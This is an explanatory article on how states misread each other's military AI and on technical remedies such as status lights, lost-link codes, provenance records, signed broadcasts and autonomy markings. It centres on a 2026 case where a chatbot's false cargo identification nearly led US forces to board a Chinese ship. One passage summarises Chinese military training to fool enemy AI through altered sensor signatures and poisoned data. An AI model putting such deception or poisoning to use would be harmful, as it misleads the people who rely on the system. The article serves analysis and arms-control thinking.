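# Technical measures that reduce misperception between states over military AI

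## How one state misreads another's military AI

Misperception is a state's false belief about what another state's forces did, can do or intend. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out its psychology in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Governments had already tried to limit it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to make their navies less likely to mistake each other's manoeuvres for attacks. Armed forces now use AI to steer aircraft and boats, sort intelligence and suggest targets, and each use creates new ways for one state to misjudge another. Engineers and arms-control specialists have responded with technical measures, which work through software or hardware rather than through promises or legal rules alone. Examples include lights that show when a boat is steering itself and digital codes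 that prove who sent a message. Some measures are in service, others are borrowed from civilian computing, and many are still proposals.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

The clearest recent example of AI contributing to a misperception comes from the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces came close to boarding the ship because of it.

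US Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii, had produced some intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of what it carried. A special operations command analyst asked a chatbot about that intelligence. According to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency whose account follows CNN's closely, the chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and emissions) from government holdings. Its answer misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

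Commanders are used to relying on that layout, and they treated the report like any other. Four sources told CNN that the military began planning to intercept the vessel. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military aircraft were in the air. Only shortly before the operation did officials examine the report more closely and discover that the analyst had used AI and that the report was wrong about the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN could not learn what the cargo was.

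All the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon answered CNN's request for comment. The many later accounts add almost no independent evidence, and some introduce errors. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two people, when a single source used both. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* changes weapons components to nuclear arms. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) misdates the episode to "last spring", which can only mean spring 2026, since the Iran war began that February.

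The most important disagreement between the retellings is over how the software got the secret material. Report describes software that drew on the secret holdings itself, whereas The Indian Express says the analyst entered the material. If the software had its own access to classified databases, it was very probably a government system. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a government or a commercial product. A former senior US official told CNN that the two differ little, describing the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", a remark repeated in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

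Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter discusses both the ship and a US strike at Minab in Iran, where, according to press reports, a targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

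### Four kinds of error

The Americans in the ship case were wrong about China because their own software had misled one of their analysts. This is one of four kinds of error, each of which calls for a different remedy.

A state can mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act. Suppose a drone loses its satellite link and drifts across a border. On the neighbour's radar, the track may look like a deliberate probe. A pilot could answer the radio or be questioned after landing, but an uncrewed system (an aircraft, ship, submarine or vehicle with nobody aboard) allows neither. The problem is older than AI. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian missile flew into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan had no means of checking that explanation and asked for a joint investigation. Several technical measures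 address this error. A status signal (a light, marking or broadcast by which a system shows its owner, mode or condition) can warn the neighbour during the event. Programmed rules of behaviour can make the system turn back or hold still when it loses contact. Afterwards, a tamper-evident log, one built to reveal later changes or deletions, could support the owner's account. Ships and many civilian drones already broadcast their identity, but opening a military system's log to a rival is only a proposal.

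A state can also misjudge what a rival's system can do. It may overestimate a drone swarm's independence and strike early out of fear, or mistake an effective defensive system for a weak one and attack it. Shared testing, in which one state lets another see part of a test's methods, results or conduct, is the obvious remedy. Between rival militaries it is still only a proposal, although researchers have already run public experiments on how language models escalate in simulated crises. Attestation, a signed statement by a hardware component about which software a machine has loaded, would help with a narrower problem. If a state had watched one version of a system under test, attestation could in principle show whether the same version was running in the field. Commercial cloud companies use attestation today, but no two rival states are known to use it this way.

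The ship case was a false alarm from a state's own AI. In such cases the software is usually a decision-support system, which analyses information or suggests actions to people, who then decide. Nobody in China did anything unusual, and no signal or log on the Chinese side would have changed the American belief in time, so the remedy has to be applied within the state that is making the mistake. A provenance record, meaning data attached to a report that shows where it came from and how it was changed, could have shown commanders that a chatbot had supplied the crucial identification of nuclear material. The record would not have corrected the identification, but commanders would have questioned its source when they first read the report, instead of in the last moments before the boarding. Companies already attach such records to photographs. Using them for intelligence reports, with AI's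 contribution marked line by line, has only been proposed.

The remaining error is believing a forged or altered message. The Debrief reported that pro-Iranian campaigns spread AI-generated and misleading images during the Iran war, including false claims that Iran had destroyed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. A forged order or apology could do more harm than a forged photograph. Digital signatures can protect against such forgeries. A digital signature is a code showing that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. Banks and software companies already rely on these signatures, but they don't show whether a message is true. The report on the Chinese ship would have passed any signature check because a real analyst produced it.

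An opponent can cause false alarms by deceiving a state's military AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, train for what they call counter-AI warfare. Troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them, and to feed junk or poisoned data into an enemy's systems. They also practise spotting errors by their own machines. A commander facing such an attack would see an ordinary alert from trusted software. It would be hard to tell in the moment whether the software had failed or an enemy had fooled it, and the two call for opposite responses.

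### Accident, inadvertence and the terms of the trade

Errors can lead to fighting through accidental or inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an accident or unplanned incident, as it would have if Pakistan had answered the stray missile with one of its own. Inadvertent escalation starts with a planned action that affects the other side in a way the planners did not foresee. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) works out the classic example, in which conventional operations threaten an opponent's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response that nobody wanted. Boarding the Chinese ship would have been a planned act, so if Beijing had answered with force that the planners had not expected, the escalation would have been inadvertent, even though it began with a chatbot's error.

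Which evidence is useful depends on whether the act was accidental or planned. After an accident, the state that owns the system needs to prove that nobody gave the order, and a log may do that. If the act was planned, the log would confirm the order, so it can only make matters worse unless the planners can also show what they believed at the time. In that case, advance notice or a working line between the two capitals, such as the US–China incident channel of 2026, is more useful.

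Many of these steps are confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are usually voluntary steps, such as notification or inspection, that make a state's military conduct easier for others to predict. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for instance, committed European and North American states to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Verification is stricter because it means checking another state's claim against evidence that does not depend on its word. A state can do this by counting missile silos from a satellite or by sending observers to an announced exercise.

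So far, diplomacy over military AI has produced unverified statements. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports that in 2024 China and the United States affirmed the importance of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither can see inside the other's command system to check. SIPRI also reports that Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, intensify escalation and lead to nuclear misuse. American analysts express similar fears.

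After CNN's story, Chinese commentators argued for more agreements of this type. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University as saying that cooperation need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data, and that mechanisms for managing risk should come first. Global Times is Chinese state media and the incident embarrassed Washington, so the timing is convenient, but the argument is reasonable. Incident notices and rules of behaviour can work without either side opening its code, though claims about what a system can do are much harder to support without that access.

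### Why software is hard to observe from outside

Cold War arms control worked by counting objects. A missile silo takes months to build and can be photographed by satellite, and an inspector can walk around a bomber. Autonomy, meaning that software chooses some of a system's actions without a person deciding each one, can't be observed this way. Two identical boats may sit at the same pier, one controlled remotely by an operator and the other choosing its own course. An overnight software update can swap their roles without any physical change to either boat.

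Inspecting the code of a military AI system would show another state only part of how the system behaves. Much modern military software relies on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training. The engineers who built such a system learn what it does largely by testing it, and a foreign inspector with a copy of the numbers would have to do the same. No state would willingly hand over that copy, because an opponent that trains its troops to deceive AI could use it to find the system's weak points. The information that would most reassure a neighbour about a system is often also the most useful for defeating it.

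Outsiders therefore rely on documents. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, read thousands of public purchase requests that the People's Liberation Army issued in 2023 and 2024 to learn what it wants from AI in command, intelligence and targeting. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, pieced together Chinese military thinking on generative AI from journals, patent applications and procurement records, and warned that its sources do not necessarily represent official policy. Such studies are good evidence of ambition, but a purchase request does not show whether the product arrived, whether it works, or how much freedom commanders allow it, and a misjudgement in a crisis would come from getting those facts wrong.

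### Why speed leaves less time to correct an error

A false belief can still be corrected between the moment a report arrives and the moment someone acts on it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, while a merchant ship takes days to cross a sea and officials can watch it the whole way. The American officials had a slow target and still found the error only when aircraft were in the air, so a tight deadline cannot be the whole explanation, and nobody had arranged for an earlier check.

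Faster analysis makes it harder for senior staff to check reports before they go out. A hypothetical office might issue 100 reports a day, 2 per cent of them with a serious error, and have enough senior staff to check 80. On average, 0.4 bad reports a day would go out unchecked. If software tripled the analysts' output at the same error rate and the number of checkers stayed the same, 220 reports a day would go out unchecked. An average of 4.4 would contain serious errors, eleven times as many as before. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one source as saying, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI pushes analysts to produce and share information faster, and others worried about analysts who rely on AI answers without checking them.

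Such errors may become more common as the US military expands its use of AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" that aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. According to TechRadar, the department later counted more than 1.3 million users of its GenAI.mil service within five months. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking output. They also said that similar errors had happened before, which, if true, makes the ship incident an unusually dangerous example of a fairly common error.

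Preparation also leaves the other side less time. A rival that sees aircraft in the air may start its own preparations, and the first state then reads these as confirmation that its report was right. By then the original error hardly matters, because each side has new and accurate evidence that the other is preparing.

Software could also speed up the checking. A tool that traces each claim in a report back to its source would have caught the mistake about the cargo within minutes, provided that the tracing was sound and somebody read the result. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that the safeguard is the traditional intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. Having a person at the end of the chain is a weaker safeguard. Before the ship episode, the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative reported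 a concern among its science advisers that a "human in the loop" of nuclear decisions may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other technologies can undermine the information on which that human relies (NTI, 2025). In the ship case, people made the decisions at every step, but for most of the process they relied on false information.

### How much a signal should change a belief

An alarm, a light on a boat and an apology over a hotline are all signals, and an observer has to decide how much weight to give each. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that is easiest to use in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

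*odds after the signal = odds before the signal × (chance of the signal if the claim is true ÷ chance of the signal if it is false)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the signal is under one explanation divided by how likely it is under another. It measures the signal's diagnostic value, or how far the signal should change an observer's belief. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is equally likely under both explanations and should not change the observer's belief.

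A warning system might catch 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases where there is no attack. If 1 case in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 cases include 100 attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. It also gives false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. An officer who hears "99 per cent accurate" and concludes from an alarm that an attack is almost certain has miscalculated, even if the system is working correctly.

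Better detection barely helps. Even if a system caught every attack, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarms tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, raises the figure to about 50 per cent. Adding a second, independent system with the same accuracy as the first instead raises it to about 91 per cent when both sound together. If the second system reads the same faulty data as the first, its agreement adds no evidence. In the ship case, the analyst's second use of AI turned the finding into a formal report, which made it look better supported but added no new evidence about the cargo (a likelihood ratio of 1).

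In a severe crisis, an observer might also reasonably raise the estimated chance of attack, before any alarm, to 1 in 20, and the same alarm would then be right about 84 per cent of the time. But crises also bring jamming, crowded skies and deliberate deception. If those raise the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent, the alarm would be right only about 51 per cent of the time. Nobody knows these rates for real military systems in war, because attacks are so rare, and a rate measured in peacetime exercises may not carry over.

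The same rule applies to what states tell each other. Suppose a drone crosses a border and its owner says that it malfunctioned. An honest owner might say so 95 per cent of the time, and an owner who sent the drone on purpose might say so 90 per cent of the time, because the excuse is easy to make. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so an observer who began at even odds should be only about 51 per cent sure of the malfunction. Now suppose the owner produces a supporting log, of a type that an honest owner could provide 95 per cent of the time and a liar could fake only 5 per cent of the time. The ratio becomes 19, and the observer should be 95 per cent sure. These figures are also only illustrative, but they show that a technical measure is valuable because it is hard for a deceiver to imitate.

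### How often wars start by mistake

Some historians and political scientists think the danger is overrated. Geoffrey Blainey (1973), in *The Causes of War*, argued that the idea of accidental war is misleading, because governments that go to war have chosen to fight. Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, searched the wars between states since 1816 for cases where one side struck first mainly because it feared the other was about to attack. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Caitlin Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks*, examined Cold War evidence and treated new technology mostly as enabling escalation that leaders have other reasons to choose.

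States have also suffered deadly mistakes without going to war over them. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran did not widen its war with Iraq, and it accepted a ceasefire within weeks. On this view, the bigger danger is a government that wants territory or domination and thinks it can win. Reassuring such a government wastes time, and giving it technical excuses may even help it.

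环球时报's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), from the Chinese-language edition of Global Times, relayed comments on CNN's story from internet users who accused the US military of blaming AI for its own poor analysis. They pointed to the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion and to the bombing of the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998. People made both errors, which is fair evidence that such disasters can happen without AI. The Iraqi case is also a reason not to treat false beliefs and deliberate wars as separate subjects, since the invasion was deliberate and a misperception helped to justify it.

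Blainey held that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength and each expects to do well. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits this theory because it was deliberate and its planners badly misjudged the resistance they would meet. If Blainey is right, misjudging capability is the most dangerous error, and military AI should make it more common because its strength lies in software that outsiders cannot see. Technical measures against this error are also the least developed.

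The small number of recorded accidental wars is also less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported the launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. A list of wars leaves out that night, and it will also leave out the day on which American officials reread the report on the Chinese ship. In both cases somebody had time to doubt the machine. Nobody knows how many such cases there have been, because states seldom publish them, so nobody can work out how much of the good record is due to sound procedure and how much to luck.

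## Lights, markings and broadcasts that identify uncrewed systems

A drone has no pilot on board to question, so a neighbouring state trying to identify it depends on signals that its owner chose to build in. Most of these signals come from civil shipping and aviation, where nearly everyone wants to be seen, while armed forces often want to stay hidden.

### Paint, lights and shapes

Warships fly a flag and most military aircraft carry a national insignia. Painted markings work poorly on uncrewed systems because many are small or fly at night, and because anyone can repaint them. In 2022 Russia painted the name Geran-2 on Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drones that it fired at Ukraine, while Iran was still denying supplying any. In March 2022 a Soviet-made Tu-141 drone crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, and Russia and Ukraine each denied launching it.

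The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), agreed in 1972, give each combination of lights a meaning. A red light on the left side of a ship and a green one on the right let another crew work out in the dark which way it is heading. Two red lights, one above the other, mean that a vessel is "not under command", or unable to manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. Two black balls mean the same by day. Sailors already have a signal for loss of control, then, and COLREGS covers warships as well as merchant ships. But vessels under 12 metres, which include many drone boats, need not show this signal. COLREGS also has no light to indicate that software is steering.

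The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code is non-mandatory and took effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). A late draft covered both autonomous and remotely operated ships, even those with crew aboard, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

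The code appears to change little about lights. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*, which relied on a marked-up draft from February, reports that the code incorporates the COLREGS rules on lights, shapes and sounds by reference. If the final text kept that approach, an autonomous ship shows the same lights as a crewed ship. This makes sense for avoiding collisions, since another mariner mainly needs to know what the ship will do next, but a naval officer trying to decide whether a close approach was deliberate needs to know more.

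IMO expects to adopt the mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030 at the latest and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*. The plan has slipped by about four years since the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described it in 2024. Six IMO sub-committees will contribute, including the one for navigation and communications, according to InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Navigation Communications and Search and Rescue* (2026). Even once in force, the code will not bind navies, because IMO intends to attach it to the main treaty on ship safety, which exempts warships. A special light for naval drones would need an amendment to COLREGS or a separate agreement between navies.

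### Position broadcasts from ships and aircraft

Ships also identify themselves by radio. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) sends a ship's identity number, position, course and speed every few seconds, and its name and destination less often. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the signal from roughly 20 nautical miles away, and satellites collect it over the open ocean. The signal's status field can be set to "not under command", the electronic equivalent of the two red lights. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on most large cargo ships.

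Aircraft have a similar system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). The aircraft works out its position by satellite navigation and transmits it about twice a second, along with its altitude, speed and a 24-bit address that identifies the airframe. Air traffic controllers and public flight-tracking websites use the signal. Many civilian drones broadcast under a related scheme, called Remote ID in the United States. It gives the drone's position and, for most models, the operator's position.

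These broadcasts are all in service, and they fail in similar ways. The crew or operator can switch them off. Warships need not use AIS, although the US Navy told its ships to use it in crowded waters after two fatal collisions in 2017. An attacker can jam the radio channel, or satellite navigation so that the ship or aircraft can no longer determine its position. Fake satellite signals are worse, because a transmitter that is working properly will then broadcast a false position.

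Someone can also fake an entire AIS or ADS-B message, since neither system checks who is sending it. In 2012 the security researchers Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon showed in a laboratory that ordinary radio equipment could create ADS-B signals for aircraft that did not exist. A case at sea came closer to causing trouble between states. In June 2021 AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships tied up in Odesa all night. Nobody has publicly established who made the false tracks. A few days later HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots.

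A navy can check a broadcast against its own radar, which, like the webcams, the sender does not control. Radar can confirm a ship's position and speed but not its name or owner, because it locates an object without showing its nationality. A replacement for AIS might help verify identity. ABS's *Brief* (2026), from an American company that certifies ships, reports that IMO has accepted the VHF Data Exchange System as an alternative. A standard AIS position report holds only 168 bits, while a common type of digital signature takes 512. The new system can carry much more data, so it has room for signatures, but navies may not use them.

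### A code for drones that have lost their link

Most larger aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to signals from ground radar. The reply includes a four-digit code that the pilot sets. Aviation authorities reserve 7500 for hijackings, 7600 for radio failures and 7700 for general emergencies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has reserved 7400 for uncrewed aircraft that have lost their control link. The drone's software can set this code by itself when contact stops, and any controller with a suitable radar will see it.

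Uncrewed aircraft can stray when they lose their control link. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and flew about 23 miles, into the restricted airspace around Washington, before operators regained control. A software fault had stopped it from returning to base as designed. The same fault would have been much harder to explain if the helicopter had been flying over a rival's capital.

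The 7400 code has limits. Transponders need electrical power, so the fault that cuts the control link may also stop the warning. Military drones near a hostile border often fly with their transponders off, and any operator can send 7400 while in full control. The neighbour may even have caused the loss of link by jamming. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends that China and the United States avoid blinding the sensors and control links of each other's uncrewed systems. It and War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* both call for an agreed way to show loss of control. Civil air traffic control has such a signal, but the two militaries have not agreed on one.

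### Identification friend or foe, and the Kuwait shootdown

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the military counterpart of the civil transponder. A fighter or missile battery sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft replies with a code that changes with time. Modern versions encrypt the exchange, so only forces that hold the right keys can read it. An enemy may still detect the transmission, which is one reason pilots sometimes turn the equipment off.

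A correct reply to an identification query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile. Suppose that 95 friendly and 5 hostile aircraft are in the air, and that 1 friendly aircraft in 10 fails to reply because of a wrong code, a fault or a switch in the wrong position. On average, 9.5 friendly aircraft will be silent along with the 5 hostile ones, so only about a third of the silent aircraft are hostile. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises wherever most of the aircraft belong to one side.

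On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the US military command for the Middle East, called the shootdown a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

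Reports differ about the weapon. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which three people familiar with early reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who said the same. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) favoured a ground-based Patriot missile as the explanation, but that fits the damage less well.

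Either way, investigators have to explain what happened with the IFF. New Lines Magazine pointed out that all three American aircraft may have failed to reply, or the Kuwaiti equipment or crew may have missed their replies. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) lists wrong codes and a malfunction as possible causes but says neither would justify firing. Western procedure is to identify an aircraft by eye when other means fail. The former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a fighter without a working transponder must still show hostile intent before anyone may attack it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses and gives no cause. New Lines Magazine also treats the incident as a warning about AI, but no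 public evidence shows that AI played a part.

In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. Inquiries found that the Tornado's transponder had not identified it as friendly and that the battery's crew lacked training and a necessary piece of equipment. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton 2026) reports the military's preliminary finding that another American aircraft was responsible. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*, a US official said such near misses were common there because defenders fly close to incoming drones and "it's hard to tell what's what".

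All these aircraft had crews, and the people who fired on them were allies or compatriots. Rivals are in a worse position because they will never share IFF keys. A state that held its enemy's keys could pass its own aircraft off as friendly. Without shared keys, IFF shows only that a rival's drone did not reply, whether the drone is lost or attacking.

### Marking a system's level of autonomy

Identifying a drone's owner doesn't reveal whether a person is steering it. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed that states mark autonomous systems to show how autonomous they are. The marking could be paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. States could also reserve certain types of aircraft or boat for certain behaviour, much as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. The proposal builds on existing practice, such as a fighter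 pilot tipping a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. That signal is credible because the opponent can see the missiles.

Autonomy can't be demonstrated this way. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that nothing about the capability forces the marking to be true. A military could paint any label on any drone, so the label is believable only if the owner has strong reasons to be honest and few to deceive. But owners can have several reasons to deceive. A government that deliberately sends a drone across a border would want it to seem autonomous so that it could blame the software. A government that wants others to keep their distance might also exaggerate autonomy, since people may hesitate to crowd a machine that could shoot back by itself. One that fears criticism of "killer robots" would instead claim that a person is always in control.

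Honest markings could mislead too, because no single label describes a drone that, for example, follows its route by itself, asks a person before firing and defends itself automatically if it loses contact. CNAS notes that operators have sometimes had accidents because they misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign observer knows far less than an operator. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that a signal people trust but misread can be at least as dangerous as no signal. For example, a captain who thought "autonomous" meant "harmless" might sail too close.

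Autonomy markings for military systems are still only a proposal, but similar markings are in use on a small scale in road traffic. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz obtained permission in California and Nevada to fit cars with turquoise lights that come on when software is driving. The lights work because the carmaker gains little by lying and the states can inspect the cars. Neither condition holds between rival navies.

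### What an outsider can check

The 2024 CNAS study argued that states with little trust in each other should limit their agreements to facts the other side can check, because rules about hidden facts create suspicion of cheating even when no one is cheating. It then sorted the facts about uncrewed systems into two lists.

Observers can check an uncrewed system's position, speed, altitude, markings, lights and everyday behaviour around other ships and aircraft. They can also see whether some systems are armed and with what. They can check AIS and ADS-B broadcasts if they compare them with data from other sensors.

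The list of things that outsiders cannot readily check is longer. It includes:

- whether a system is under remote control or acting autonomously;
- what its software or its remote operators would do in an extreme case, such as an attack or a very close approach;
- how the owner would react if someone damaged, seized or destroyed it;
- whether a state or a contractor is operating it, as with the Saildrone boats that a company ran for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf;
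- which state owns or controls it, since several countries often buy the same model;
- how many such systems are in an area;
- whether it carries a nuclear weapon.

The value of autonomy markings depends on whether observers can verify them. An observer can see that a turquoise light is on but cannot confirm that it correctly indicates autonomous operation. CNAS notes that autonomous and remotely piloted weapons look essentially the same. Listening for a control signal helps only a little, because a remotely piloted drone can stay silent for long periods and an autonomous one may still send back video. An opponent could also provoke a drone to see how it reacts, which the study mentions as a way to collect intelligence, but this would be a poor way to calm a crisis.

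The items about ownership show that these signals are far from solving the attribution problem. After the Zagreb crash, investigators had the wreckage, and two governments still denied launching the drone. A boat at sea that is controlled by a contractor, flies no flag and is for sale in several countries would be harder to attribute.

Checking signals from a distance has a political advantage, because a state can look at a neighbour's lights or track its boats on radar without sending inspectors. According to CNAS, Chinese officials tend to treat mutual trust as a precondition for verification and to suspect that inspections favour the stronger side.

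Identification also has little effect when a state already knows what it is looking at. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and caused it to crash. The Russian pilots had not mistaken it for anything else. CNAS judged that confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the collision. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises such measures looked likely to fail in a full crisis, so they may be most useful in the weeks before one.

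### Cheap signals and costly ones

A signal is costly if its sender will lose money, reputation or political standing when the promise or threat behind it turns out to be empty, and cheap if a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this old idea from international relations to AI. It describes four ways to make signals costly. Governments can tie their hands with public commitments that are embarrassing to break, sink costs they will never recover, take on instalment costs that continue into the future, or accept reducible costs, which they bear at the start but can earn back by behaving as promised.

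A "control lost" signal can be strong evidence that a drone crossed a border by accident, if few deliberate intruders send it. Suppose that 10 per cent of drone incursions across a border are deliberate and the rest are real losses of control. Suppose also that the signal accompanies 90 per cent of the real losses but only 10 per cent of the deliberate incursions. Out of 1,000 incursions, 810 of the 900 real losses and 10 of the 100 deliberate incursions would produce the signal. The chance that a drone sending it is there on purpose would therefore be 10 in 820, or about 1.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for all incursions.

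Now suppose that intruders learn to send the signal 90 per cent of the time. They then account for 90 of 900 signals, or 10 per cent, which is the probability the observer assigned before seeing the signal, so it no longer helps to identify intruders. If half the intruders send it, the figure is about 5.8 per cent, so a partly abused signal is still somewhat useful. But the more a neighbour relaxes on seeing the signal, the more an intruder gains by sending it, so a signal that is easy to send will tend to lose its value.

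In the first case, a reliable signal also makes its absence more alarming. Among the 1,000 incursions, 90 real losses and 90 deliberate intruders send no signal, so a silent drone has a 50 per cent chance of being hostile, up from 10 per cent. The silent drones would include any whose power failed along with its link. States that adopt such a signal would therefore need to agree in advance that silence does not prove an attack, which is how Western pilots already treat a missing IFF reply.

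Expensive signalling equipment does little to deter false lost-link signals, because a government that fits it to its whole fleet will also have it on the drones it sends to intrude on purpose. Measures that mainly penalise lying work better. A state could announce that its drones are programmed to turn for home at once along a published route whenever they send the lost-link code. An intruder using the code would then have to abandon its mission or be exposed on radar. The state could also promise to let its neighbour keep any such drone that lands, which is a greater loss if the drone is spying. Reputation also discourages lying, because a state that reports its fifth lost link of the year at the same naval base is unlikely to be believed. All these measures depend on the neighbour seeing what happens next, so they work better for a slow drone than for one that is minutes from its target.

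### Signed signals and the digital emblem

Third parties can also fake a signal, as the false track of HMS Defender showed. Digital signatures address this problem, and the closest model for using them between enemies is the digital emblem that the International Committee of the Red Cross has been working on since about 2020. It would show armies that the law of war protects a hospital's computers and data, as a red cross painted on the roof does for the building.

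*ADEM* (2023), by Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich, describes a design in which a hospital publishes a short machine-readable statement that a particular system has protection, and signs it with a secret key. A government or another recognised authority signs a second statement that vouches for the hospital's key. Before an operation, military hackers can use software to look for this emblem and check both signatures. No attacker would risk looking if it revealed them as a hacker, so the emblem travels by ordinary internet channels that anybody might use. By 2025 the project had prototypes, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, had set up a group on digital emblems, but no treaty yet gave the emblem legal force.

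The same method could suit drones better than IFF, which depends on secrets that both sides must hold. With a digital signature, only the signer holds the secret key, and every navy in the world can have the public key needed to check the signature. A drone that had lost its link could broadcast a signed message reporting this, along with its owner, its position and the time. A rival with the public key could check the message in a fraction of a second without learning anything that would help it forge another.

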